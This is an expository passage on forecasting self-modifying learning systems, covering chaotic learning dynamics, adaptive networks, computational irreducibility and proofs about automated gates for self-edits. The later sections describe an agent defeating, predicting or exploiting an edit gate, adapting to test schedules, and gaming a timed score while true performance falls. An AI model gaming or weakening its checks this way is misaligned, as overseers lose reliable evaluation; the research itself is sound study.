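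Q(t+1) = (1 − α)·Q(t) + latest payoff

where α sets how quickly old payoffs fade. Learning tended to settle when memories were short and one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, it usually kept moving, in cycles or chaotically, and this happened over a large range of settings.

The chaos was often high-dimensional, meaning that many independent quantities are needed to describe the motion. This makes the motion hard to forecast from past data. When only a few quantities matter, a forecaster can search the record for a similar moment and see what happened next, but a close match almost never occurs when there are many. Sato and colleagues estimate that the data needed becomes enormous above about five dimensions. Galla and Farmer's games have 98 dimensions, although the chaotic motion may not use all of them.

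Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model beyond two players. Their calculations indicate that the range of settings in which learning reliably reaches a single stable outcome shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. They conclude that complex behaviour such as chaos is the norm in complicated games with many players. Their results apply to randomly generated games and one family of learning rules. When players' interests overlap and their memories are long, learning can settle into one of many stable outcomes instead of becoming chaotic.

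In all these models the learning rule stays fixed, so chaos does not require rules that change. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* notes that real players would probably change their way of learning as the game went on. Changing a learning rule can lengthen the range of a forecast as well as shorten it. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) found that adding mistakes to the learning rule caused chaos in some cases, but in others suppressed it and led the players to equilibrium.

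### What chaos leaves predictable

Some features of a system's path remain stable even when nobody can predict the exact path for long. In Sato and colleagues' game, every path gives the players the same average payoff as the equilibrium. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) describes an attempt to reconstruct the equations of a chaotic version of the game from very little data. The reconstructed system's overall pattern of motion was almost indistinguishable from that of the true system.

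Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved a similar result for a large population choosing between two options, such as two roads that become slower as more people use them. In the simplest case, where everyone starts alike and learns at the same rate, the share x that takes the first road changes from one day to the next according to

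x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x − b)))

Here b is the share of drivers on the first road at which both roads are equally slow, and a is the learning rate. Suppose b is 60% and the share starts at 50%. With slow learning (a = 2), it rises to 55%, 57% and 59% over the next three days and settles at 60%. With fast learning (a = 20), it swings to 88%, then 3%, then almost 100%, because drivers overreact to the previous day's traffic.

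If one road slows down more than the other for the same traffic, fast enough learning always leads to chaos. The population's share, averaged over time, still converges to b, even when drivers learn at different rates. An individual driver's average may not converge. The chaos also makes journeys slower on average than at equilibrium.

Forecasters can sometimes predict the type of behaviour too. Galla and Farmer calculated the approximate boundary between stable and unstable learning from the length of the players' memories, how strongly they respond to past payoffs and how much their interests conflict. Someone who knows these values can estimate in advance whether a complicated game is likely to settle. But stable averages and a known type of behaviour may not help forecasters predict when a single event will happen, such as when a system will first acquire an ability.

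### Possibilities that nobody can list

Even a chaotic system has a known set of possible states. In rock–paper–scissors, every strategy consists of three probabilities, and the forecaster only has to work out which strategies the players will use. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that biological evolution has no known set of possible states. Physicists choose the relevant variables, such as position and momentum, before writing equations for how they change. In evolution, the relevant variables include the functions of body parts, and new functions keep appearing.

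Their main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac that held both air and water and could become useful for controlling buoyancy. Before that, the lung did not control buoyancy, and a biologist listing its functions would have had no reason to include buoyancy control. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them, so the new function also created a new habitat.

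Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could list every such change of use that might occur in humans over the next three million years, because the usefulness of a part depends on environments that do not exist yet, and nobody could tell when the list was complete. They conclude that no procedure can list all the uses of a part and that nobody can write equations of motion for evolution. If they are right, this is a more serious obstacle than chaos or chance, because a forecaster cannot assign odds to possible outcomes without some description of them.

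The best-known objection is that physics already defines the full set of possibilities. Every organism is an arrangement of particles, so the first fish with a swim bladder was one of the possible arrangements long before it evolved. Its evolution added nothing to that set, even though nobody had described that part of it as "a fish with a swim bladder".

Longo and colleagues reply that only a tiny part of this set will ever occur. Making every possible protein of 200 amino acids would take 10³⁹ times the lifetime of the universe, even if every particle in it took part. Which complex things exist therefore depends on history. They add that natural selection acts on functions, which a list of particle positions does not identify.

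The first part of this reply shows only that the set is too large to search. Given enough time, a short program could list all 20²⁰⁰ of those proteins in order. The claim about functions is stronger, because two identical sacs can have different uses in different environments. But people's inability to name all future uses does not prove that no procedure could, and a forecaster might be able to use broader categories instead. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar camera-like eyes independently, so some general outcomes may be likely even when their details are not.

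Novelty also does not require new laws. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* notes that the physical and chemical mechanisms of life have stayed largely the same for about four billion years. Life has kept producing new forms because so many combinations are possible.

For artificial systems, the strength of the argument depends on whether a change adds a new kind of variable or only more variables of a known kind. Longo and colleagues accept that physicists can handle a growing number of particles, because each new particle has known properties. An evolved network that adds connections is similar, since every new connection has the same kinds of internal state as the old ones. A self-modifying agent's possible programs can also be listed in order of length. The argument is stronger when applied to predicting what people or other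 programs will use the agent for. But nobody could list every use of a fixed language model in advance either, so the argument would show that changing rules make prediction harder only if those changes open up new uses faster than ordinary training does.

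## The view that coupled change adds complexity but no new barrier

In the experiment by Adams and colleagues, the program used one fixed procedure to work out each new rule for the organism. The same is true of coupled change in general, where what looks like a changing law is part of the state of a larger system with a fixed law. If this argument is right, coupled change can make forecasting harder by adding variables to track, but it doesn't make prediction impossible in any way that fixed rules don't already.

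### Putting the rule into the state

The equations for coupled change update the parameters w, the structure S and the learning rule R separately. We can collect all three into one larger state, zₜ = (wₜ, Sₜ, Rₜ), and write

zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, dₜ)

At each step, F applies the current rule Rₜ to the parameters, then uses G and H to find the next structure and the next rule. Because G and H stay the same, F is a fixed law, and the learning rule is part of the state it acts on. Similarly, when a program edits its own code, the processor still carries out each instruction as before. If G and H can also change, they become part of the state too, as does whatever changes them, until we reach something the system cannot alter.

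If the system's actions affect its data dₜ, the state must also include the system's environment. If the data come from outside, the forecaster must know or estimate them, as in ordinary training.

*Adaptive Dynamical Networks* uses this construction for networks whose wiring changes, adding one state variable for each link. If a law depends on time, adding a clock variable makes it fixed. The review also describes the ordinary training of a deep network in this form, with the weights as the changing links. On this view, a network that redesigns itself differs from one with a fixed design only in how many of its variables change.

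### A whole that must repeat

The organisms with state-dependent rules show what the larger state looks like. When the organism and its environment each have seven cells, each has 2⁷ possible states, and the organism has 2⁸ possible rules. The environment's rule is fixed, so the number of joint states is

2⁷ × 2⁷ × 2⁸ = 2²² = 4,194,304

Because each joint state has exactly one successor, the whole system must return to an earlier joint state within 4,194,304 steps and repeat from then on. An isolated row of seven cells must repeat within 128 steps, so coupling raises the limit by a factor of 32,768 but does not remove it.

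Adams and colleagues accept this, so they apply their test of unbounded evolution only to part of a system. They also note that a part can go longer without repeating than it could in isolation, even if its rule never changes. For example, seven neighbouring cells inside a much wider ordinary cellular automaton need not repeat within 128 steps, because the surrounding cells keep influencing them.

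The larger state can even provide a shortcut. A table listing the successor of every joint state would take up about 11.5 megabytes. Applying the table twice gives the state two steps ahead, so one can build a second table of two-step jumps, then one of four-step jumps, and so on. After 22 doublings, a single lookup gives the state 4,194,304 steps ahead. Building the tables takes more work than simulating one run, so they are worthwhile only for forecasting many runs. They also soon become impractical as the system grows, since 100 cells in each row would give about 4 × 10⁶² joint states, far too many to store.

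### Unknown, unbounded or too large

Critics can accept that a fixed law exists and still doubt that it helps, because a forecaster may not know the whole state. *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, a review by Gross and Blasius, gives the example of epidemic models that rely on detailed surveys of who meets whom. Even a perfect survey is of little use if people change their contacts once the epidemic starts.

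A system may also be able to keep adding parts. Its number of possible joint states then has no limit, so the proof that it must repeat no longer works. The Game of Life on an unlimited grid also has no limit on its number of states, and some questions about it are undecidable even though its rule never changes. Prediction can therefore still face a barrier even if coupled change adds no new one.

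Even a finite state may be too large to use. A network of 1,000 nodes can have a million link weights, each of which becomes a variable if the wiring adapts. *Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013) describes predicting how states and wiring change together as one of the most significant challenges in research on complex networks. According to *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, researchers have derived conditions for several kinds of complex behaviour in fairly small systems, but don't yet know how to extend them to larger ones.

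The enlarged-state argument applies to every process that a computer can run, so it refutes the claim that a changing rule is a barrier in principle. But nobody can forecast some of those processes, so the argument cannot show that forecasts will be computationally practical, precise or long-range. To make such forecasts, forecasters need a way to ignore most of the state.

### Fast learning and slow structural change

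One way is to use differences in speed. Suppose that x is a learned weight and s is a number that describes the structure, both measured from a midpoint so that they can be negative. A dot means a rate of change:

ẋ = x − x³ + s

ṡ = −εx

Each variable affects the other. If ε is small, learning is fast and structural change is slow. With s held at 0, x settles at −1 or 1, depending on where it starts.

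Suppose x settles at −1. Because x is negative, s slowly rises, and the settled value of x rises with it. When s reaches 0.385, the settled value has risen to −0.58 and disappears. The only remaining settled value is about 1.15, so x jumps to it. Now x is positive, so s falls until this settled value also disappears and x jumps back to a negative value.

A forecaster can estimate the time between jumps without following the learning. If x is always at its settled value, then s = x³ − x, and the second equation gives a time of (3/2 − ln 2)/ε, or about 0.807/ε. The table compares this estimate with the result of solving both equations together. In the last row, the changes are too gradual to call jumps, so the time listed is half a cycle.

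| Speed of structural change (ε) | Time estimated from settled values | Time from both equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8,070 | 8,140 |
| 0.01 | 81 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The estimate is within 1% when structure changes very slowly, but too short by a factor of four when both variables change at similar speeds. Solving both equations works in every row, so prediction is still possible when the shortcut fails, but it takes more work.

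The example also shows how gradual structural change can produce something like an emergent capability. Someone who extrapolated the slow rise of x from −1 to −0.58 would miss the jump, but could calculate where it would happen if they knew the first equation.

*Adaptive Dynamical Networks* gives the general condition for this method, which comes from the Fenichel–Tikhonov theorem. Roughly, if the fast variables return to their settled values at a definite rate after a small disturbance, the true path stays close to those values when the slow change is slow enough. In the example, the rate of return is 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at x = −1 to zero where the settled value disappears, so the guarantee ends where the jump begins. The condition can fail even in a network of three nodes with one slowly adapting variable, where some paths are highly sensitive to small changes.

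The estimates in the table are all too early. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes the same effect when an outside parameter changes at a finite speed. The jump comes considerably later than predicted by an analysis that holds the parameter constant.

### When both change at similar speeds

Settled values can mislead even if they never disappear. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe rate-induced tipping, in which a system leaves its settled state because conditions change too fast. A simple equation shows how this can happen:

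ẋ = (x + λ)² − 1

If λ stays fixed, x settles at −λ − 1. If λ rises at a steady rate r, this settled value keeps moving. At r = 0.5, x follows it at a distance of 0.29. Above r = 1, x moves further and further away from it, although a settled value exists at every moment. *Hopf bifurcations in fast/slow systems with rate-dependent tipping* (2016) calls such a threshold the critical rate.

*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) proves that a system avoids this problem and follows its settled state if the change is slow enough and that state stays stable throughout. In coupled change, however, the speed of structural change may depend on what the system has learned. The system could then cross a critical rate without any outside cause, and a forecaster would need to predict the speed of the change as well as its direction.

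Gross and Blasius explain that when the wiring changes much more slowly than the nodes, only the nodes' average behaviour affects the wiring. When the two change at similar speeds, they interact directly, so a forecaster can no longer average one of them out. Other methods still work, as Gross and Blasius show with the example of an epidemic.

In the standard version of this model, people catch a disease from infected contacts, recover, and can catch it again. On a fixed network, the share of people infected is enough to describe the overall course of the epidemic. As the disease becomes more infectious, the epidemic goes through at most one transition, from dying out to persisting. In the adaptive version, healthy people also drop infected contacts and replace them with healthy ones. The epidemic can then appear or collapse suddenly. For some settings, whether it dies out or persists depends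 on the starting point, and for others it rises and falls in cycles. The cycles occur because rewiring isolates infected people but also packs healthy people into a dense cluster, through which the disease eventually spreads.

Three variables are enough to capture this behaviour: the number of infected people, the number of links between two infected people and the number between two healthy people. To obtain equations for them, researchers must estimate how often chains of three people occur. One common estimate is

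[SSI] ≈ [SS]·[SI] / [S]

Here S means a healthy person, I means an infected one, and brackets denote how often the pattern inside them occurs. According to *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, this approximation agrees quite well with direct simulations of many networks, although nobody has proved in general when such approximations hold.

The adaptive model is harder to forecast because its outcome can depend on its starting point, but it needs only two more variables, however many links the network has. Gross and Blasius add that an adaptive network is not necessarily harder to analyse than a static one, because rewiring mixes the nodes' surroundings and averages may then describe them better. But averages can fail if the nodes split into groups with different roles.

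### Patterns that recur in adaptive networks

Such splits are one of four patterns that Gross and Blasius found across models from different fields. The other three are that simple local rules produce complex wiring, that networks as a whole behave in more complex ways than similar static networks, and that networks tend to organise themselves towards a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of behaviour.

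Bornholdt and Rohlf's model, which the review describes, shows this last tendency. Each node is on or off, and its neighbours influence whether it switches. After the network has settled into a pattern of activity, the program checks one random node. If the node has not changed its state during the pattern, it gains a link, and if it has, it loses one. In simulations, the average number of links per node, K, approached

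K = 2 + 12.4·N^(−0.47)

where N is the number of nodes. This gives 3.4 links for 100 nodes and 2.2 for 10,000, whatever the initial wiring. The formula is a fit to simulations, but there is also an explanation for the limit of 2. In large networks, almost all nodes are frozen below two links per node and almost all are active above it, so the rule adds links below that point and removes them above it.

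The structure can also be predictable when the activity of individual nodes is chaotic. Jost and Kolwankar (2008), in *Evolution of network structure by temporal learning*, simulated networks of 16 to 2,048 chaotic nodes. Most of the networks started with every node linked to every other. The learning rule strengthened a link when activity in its source tended to come before activity in its target, and weakened it when the order was reversed. Links whose strength fell below zero disappeared permanently.

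The number of surviving links was roughly proportional to the number of nodes. Of the 13 ways to connect three nodes, only four remained, whatever the network's size or learning speed. Two-way links disappeared because whatever the rule adds to a link in one direction, it takes from the link in the other. Based on simulations, Jost and Kolwankar suggest that nodes and links together have an attractor, a set of states towards which the whole system evolves, but they do not prove it.

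### A critical rate of exploration

Kianercy and Galstyan (2013), in *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents*, derived a prediction from the coupled equations themselves. Their agents repeatedly choose whom to play a game with and which of two actions to take, and learn both choices from the payoffs. With three players x, y and z, the probability c_xy that x chooses to play with y changes according to

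ċ_xy = c_xy·(1 − c_xy)·[r_xy − r_xz + T·ln((1 − c_xy)/c_xy)]

r_xy is the payoff that x expects from choosing y, and depends on how y plays and how often y chooses x in return. T is the exploration rate, which measures how much agents vary their choices instead of always taking the best-paying one. The last term pulls x towards choosing both partners equally often. A similar equation describes how each player's actions change, so behaviour and network structure affect each other.

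Without exploration, a uniform network, in which everyone plays equally often with everyone else, is unstable. In simulations with more players, the network usually breaks into stars, each with a central player whose partners play only with that player. Above a critical exploration rate, the uniform network becomes stable. Kianercy and Galstyan calculated whether small disturbances to the uniform network grow or fade, so the threshold can be found without simulating the learning.

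In their prisoner's dilemma example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an isolated player also gets 0, their formulas put the threshold at about T = 0.375. In their coordination game example, exploration also reduces the number of possible outcomes. Below T = 0.36, players in a uniform network can all settle at either of two stable rates of choosing the first action, but above it only one stable rate remains.

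This successfully predicts which structures can last, but not always which one will form. Several stars can be stable under the same conditions, and the starting point determines which one forms. The number of variables also grows quickly, from six for three players to 9,900 for 100, and Kianercy and Galstyan call the full stability analysis intractable in the most general case. Their model assumes that an agent behaves the same way towards every partner, and the learning rule never changes.

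### A performance bound for evolving networks

A recent result gives a guarantee for a system closer to evolved neural networks. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, studied a method with two loops. The outer loop selects among network structures, and the inner loop adjusts the weights of each structure while it performs a task. Their measure is regret, which here means the total loss over T rounds minus the loss of the best single combination of structure and weights in hindsight. The loss in each round lies between 0 and 1. They proved that

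expected regret ≤ C·D·U·√T + √(T·ln M / 2)

The first term covers learning the weights. D is the width of the allowed range of weights, U is the largest possible update, and C describes how well the updates track real improvement. The second term covers the choice among M structures. With 1,000 structures and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 186, or about 0.019 per round. With a million structures, it rises only to 0.026 per round, so adding many more structures need not make average performance much harder to guarantee. Both terms grow more slowly than T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

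The bound limits how far average performance can fall short of the best available combination. It does not show which combination is best or when a particular ability will appear. If every structure in the pool is bad at the task, the bound is of little use.

The assumptions are also demanding. The pool of structures is finite and fixed in advance, the outer loop receives the loss of every structure in every round, and the weight updates must point in a direction that reduces the loss. Lin and Chen point out that practical methods are more complicated. They tested one such method, which evolves new structures, on four control tasks with 30 random seeds. On the three harder tasks, it reached higher final scores than a standard evolutionary method, and its scores varied less between seeds. The standard method also changes structure and weights, but only between trials, so the gain came from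 letting the weights keep learning during the task.

Lin and Chen used three learning rules, all of which strengthen or weaken connections according to local activity and reward. Each rule keeps the same form throughout, so the bound does not yet cover systems in which the structure and learning rule change together. Lin and Chen suggest adapting the learning rules as a possible next step.

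## What proofs about self-modifying systems rule out

Lin and Chen proved that one kind of evolving network cannot, on average, fall far short of the best available design. Other researchers have proved limits on what anyone can know in advance about a system that changes itself. Each limit rules out something specific, such as an exact schedule of future adaptations or a perfect test for improvements. If a limit also applies to systems with fixed rules, as is usually the case, it does not show that changing structure and learning rule together makes prediction harder.

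### Processes without a shortcut

If a process is computationally irreducible, nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most complex processes are like this. His main examples are rows of cells like those Adams and colleagues used, but each row's rule never changes.

Some of these rules have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell is alive at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is alive now. Simulating 1,024 steps from a single live cell takes about a million cell updates. But after any power-of-two number of steps, exactly two cells are alive, each that many places from the start, one on either side. Anyone who knows this pattern can write down the state at step 1,024 without simulating it. For other rules, such as Rule 30, nobody has found a comparable pattern.

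To make the conjecture precise, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, defined what it means for a process to have no shortcut. They call a process irreducible if any program that computes its nth state, for every n, must produce along the way data from which each earlier state can be recovered with very little extra work. Requiring every program to pass through the same states as the process would not work, because a program could pass through slightly altered states and correct the last one. They proved that, for an irreducible process, no program can improve on the most efficient step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor.

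The theorem applies only to processes that meet the definition, and Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process does. Their candidates included Rule 30, Rule 110 and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ. The digits of 2ⁿ are a poor candidate because repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰²⁴ in ten multiplications instead of 1,024 doublings, which is less work overall if the multiplication method is fast. A process can therefore look irreducible simply because nobody has thought of a shortcut, and Bedau's R pentomino had the same problem.

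*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) found that the results of very small programs could usually be predicted without running them to the end. The study used Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, with three internal states and two symbols. Each machine ran on 21 inputs for up to 1,000 steps. A formula-finding program then searched for a pattern in the finished results and used it to predict the unfinished ones, including how long each run would take and how much memory it would use. After some improvements, the program failed on only eight of 1,684 selected machines, or 0.47%. These eight had extremely fast-growing outputs, and one needed 894,481,409 steps to finish. The result may not carry over to larger programs, which can behave in more complicated ways.

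A forecaster may be able to predict a coarser description of a system even without a shortcut for every detail. Zenil and colleagues discuss work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who replaced groups of cells with single cells and found that some apparently irreducible automata then followed simpler, predictable rules. The method does not seem to help much with Rule 30. Irreducibility would thus make exact forecasts require more computation and limit their lead time, but it need not prevent a forecast of large-scale behaviour. Irreducibility is also not specific to systems whose structure and learning rule change together, since every example here has a fixed rule.

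### Adaptation on an unknowable schedule

Undecidability is a stronger obstacle, because extra computing time does not remove it. The standard example is the halting problem, in which Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Undecidability can arise even when the rule is fixed, as in the Game of Life. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so some questions about what a row of unlimited length will eventually do are as hard as the halting problem.

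In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil extend this reasoning to evolution. They call a system adapted when a short program can compute a description of the environment from the system's current state. For instance, an organism's genes might contain enough information for a short set of rules to locate food on a grid.

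Suppose we want to know whether a program T will ever stop. We can build a system that stays unadapted while T is running and becomes adapted once T stops. The system's rule is fixed and simple, and anyone can compute its state at any given step. But even with complete knowledge of the rule, the starting state and the environment, no procedure can always determine whether and when such systems will adapt, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

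Hernández-Orozco and colleagues say that a system shows strong open-ended evolution if its complexity keeps reaching new heights without ever falling back much. One of their measures of complexity, sophistication, counts only the structured part of an object's shortest description. Sophistication is low for a row of zeros, which is very regular, and for a row of coin flips, whose details follow no pattern. Their main theorem is that no program can compute the times at which a system with strong open-ended evolution is adapted. Any program that lists only correct times can list only finitely many of them.

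The proof is by contradiction. If a program could compute the time of the ith adaptation, that program and the system's fixed rule would together produce the ith adapted state from i alone. The program and the rule have a fixed length, and for infinitely many values of i, the digits of i follow no pattern, so the resulting state contains hardly any structure beyond what is in the program and the rule. Its sophistication is therefore low, and the system's complexity must repeatedly drop, which contradicts the assumption.

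The theorem rules out a complete schedule of future adaptations, but not a correct forecast of the next ten or an estimate of how often adaptations will occur. It applies only to systems with an unlimited number of possible states, which excludes any computer with fixed memory, since such a computer must eventually repeat itself. The paper contains no computable system that meets the strong condition. Its one example, adapted from work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, evolves programs that produce ever larger numbers, but choosing the next program requires solving the halting problem.

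The proof does not involve structure and learning rule changing together, because the rule that turns each state into the next never changes. The short program that relates each adapted state to its environment does change, and no procedure can compute the whole sequence of these programs either. A system with a fixed rule may seem to an observer to keep acquiring new ones.

Complexity can also grow under a fixed rule when programs interact. *Emergence of complex data from simple local rules in a network game* (Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani, 2020) studies networks of randomly generated programs, each scored by the size of the number it outputs. Every program follows the same rule: it copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour has done better. If good solutions spread through the network quickly enough, the average complexity programs gain from being connected grows without limit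 as the population grows.

Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an agent cannot, in general, compute how far ahead its predictions of a chaotic system will remain accurate. This would make a forecast's lead time uncertain as well as short. However, the paper only sketches a proof, and its chaotic system has a fixed rule.

### A perfect test for self-edits

Many self-modifying agents rely on a gate, which is a program, such as a test suite or automated reviewer, that accepts or rejects each proposed edit. The gate has to predict from a limited check whether the edit will make the agent better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no gate can always predict this correctly.

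The true score is very simple. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A perfect gate would accept every edit that raises this score, reject every other edit, and always decide in finite time.

Suppose that somebody has built such a gate, and that the current agent, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. Now consider a candidate replacement, q, that works as follows:

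1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so no perfect gate exists. q needs access to its own code to run the gate on it, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists.

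A gate that chooses from a list of proposals instead of judging every one runs into the same problem. Moser and colleagues considered a search program that must return an improvement whenever the list contains one, and that may read the code of the program generating the list. They constructed a generator whose first proposal is a new q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. This q runs the search, outputs 0 if the search chooses it, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search chooses q, then q is no better than p. If it does not, q is an improvement, but every other proposal the search could return is a copy of p.

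Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. An ordinary program could calculate how often the gate accepts across all possible sequences of flips and return the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code may stop an agent from constructing q, but some proposal that defeats the gate still exists. Moser and colleagues exclude gates that consult a person, because their theorems apply only to automated procedures.

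The first result is close to Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and say that their mathematical tools are not new. Their additions include an explicit program that defeats the gate, the result about searching, and conditions under which a gate can work.

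Neither theorem depends on repeated self-modification. The same q would defeat the gate even if it were comparing two fixed programs from different companies. Coupled change may still matter in practice, because an agent that sees which of its edits pass can learn to predict the gate and exploit its mistakes. That could make failures more frequent, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often.

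A gate can also avoid one kind of mistake by making more of the other. A gate that rejects every edit never approves a bad one. A more useful example is the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes its code only after proving that doing so will increase its expected success. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad edit, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. Forecasts can therefore be certain for edits that have proofs, but many other edits have no forecast at all.

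### Tests with a time limit

Real tests stop after a fixed time. If a program scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within T steps, the gate can run it for T steps and check the output. Moser and colleagues proved that if the number of proposals and the time spent generating each one are also limited, an exhaustive search finds an improvement in the timed score whenever one exists. For example, with 100 proposals, a million steps to generate each and a million to test each, the search simulates at most 201 million steps, including a million to test the current agent.

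The time limit also prevents the trick that defeated the perfect gate. To make its behaviour depend on the decision, q must run the whole search itself. But the search takes more than T steps, because it tests each candidate for up to T steps, so q cannot finish within the time limit and scores 0.

Similar guarantees hold for an agent that acts in an environment if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on the agent's computing time per round, and exactly computable probabilities and rewards, though few real environments are specified this precisely.

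A larger weakness is that the timed score can improve while the true score gets worse. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of edits that each replace slow successes with fewer, faster ones. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Accepted edits | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Never solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
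| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each edit makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow one. This adds one success to the timed score, so the edit meets the gate's standard and passes. Someone extrapolating that score would forecast steady improvement, even though the agent can eventually solve only half as many tasks as it could at the start.

This proof requires a sequence of edits, so it comes closer than the earlier proofs to a difficulty specific to systems that change themselves. Unlike them, it doesn't require a program that refers to itself or an attempt to deceive the gate. But a human developer who selected new versions by the same timed score could make the same mistakes. The construction shows only that such a sequence is possible, not that it is common.

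Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss because the slow solutions would count again. They do not know how quickly the two scores could diverge if an agent learned the schedule of these longer tests and adapted to it.

### When a changing learner can still generalise

Even if a gate measures the right thing, an agent may do well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Wang and colleagues asked when a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee against this. They take the five components of their learner in turn and ask how changing each one affects the functions that the learner could end up using:

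- **Algorithmic** changes, which alter the update rule, affect which function the learner finds but not which functions are available.
- **Representational** changes directly alter the range of available functions.
- **Architectural** changes alter the wiring or the flow of information, and matter for the guarantee through the functions they make available.
- **Substrate** changes alter the computing machinery. Moving to an equivalent computer is harmless, but an agent that cuts its memory to a fixed number of states may lose the ability to learn even simple rules.
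- **Metacognitive** changes alter how the agent chooses and approves edits, so they determine which of the other changes happen.

The reachable family is the set of all input-output functions that the learner could end up using under its own policy for accepting edits. Wang and colleagues measure its capacity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules that label every number above some threshold as positive and the rest as negative has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can give a single point either label, but they can never label the smaller of two points positive and the larger negative.

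The guarantee, from classical learning theory, is that with enough examples the learner's error will probably be close to the lowest error that any function in the family can achieve. The number of examples needed depends only on the family and on the desired accuracy and confidence, not on the source of the examples, so the guarantee is called distribution-free. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if its reachable family has a finite VC dimension.

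Their main example is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It calculates a polynomial

w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d·x^d

and uses the sign of the result as its answer. The learner can make two kinds of edit. It can switch the method it uses to find the weights, for instance from ordinary gradient descent to a method that also uses curvature, or it can raise the degree d.

Switching the fitting method doesn't change the set of possible polynomials, so the guarantee holds through any number of switches as long as each method finds the weights that best fit the training data. Raising the degree, d, adds new functions to the set, whose VC dimension is d + 1. The guarantee still holds if d has a fixed limit. A limit of 10, for example, keeps the VC dimension at or below 11. If d can rise without limit, the guarantee fails because the set of polynomials the system can reach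 has infinite VC dimension.

To see why, suppose the learner has 20 examples at different points, each labelled by a coin flip. Raising the degree never makes the best fit worse, and by degree 19 some polynomial fits all 20 examples perfectly. Each edit may have seemed justified, but the final polynomial will be right only half the time on new coin flips. With more examples, the learner could detect this failure, but if the degree has no limit, it could then raise the degree again to fit those examples too.

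In the upper bound that Wang and colleagues use, the possible gap between training error and true error is roughly proportional to

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where K is the VC dimension, m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 0.12 for polynomials of degree 10 and 1.0 for polynomials of degree 1,000. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the second value gives no useful guarantee.

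One proposed pair of checks preserves the guarantee. An edit must reduce the error on separate validation data by a sufficient margin, and the new functions must belong to a family whose capacity was limited in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ, which limits how many edits the agent can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best function in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten edits. This forecast holds only if the agent cannot weaken the checks. If it can edit them, something else must ensure that those edits respect the same capacity limit.

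### What the learning guarantee leaves out

Wang and colleagues mostly analyse changes to one component at a time, with the others held fixed. When an agent changes several components together, they say, the limit on capacity must apply to the whole family of functions the agent can reach, not just to each version separately. For example, a family with only one function has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move among infinitely many such families may be able to reach every possible function. Wang and colleagues consider it an open problem to find practical measures of capacity that remain valid when changes combine.

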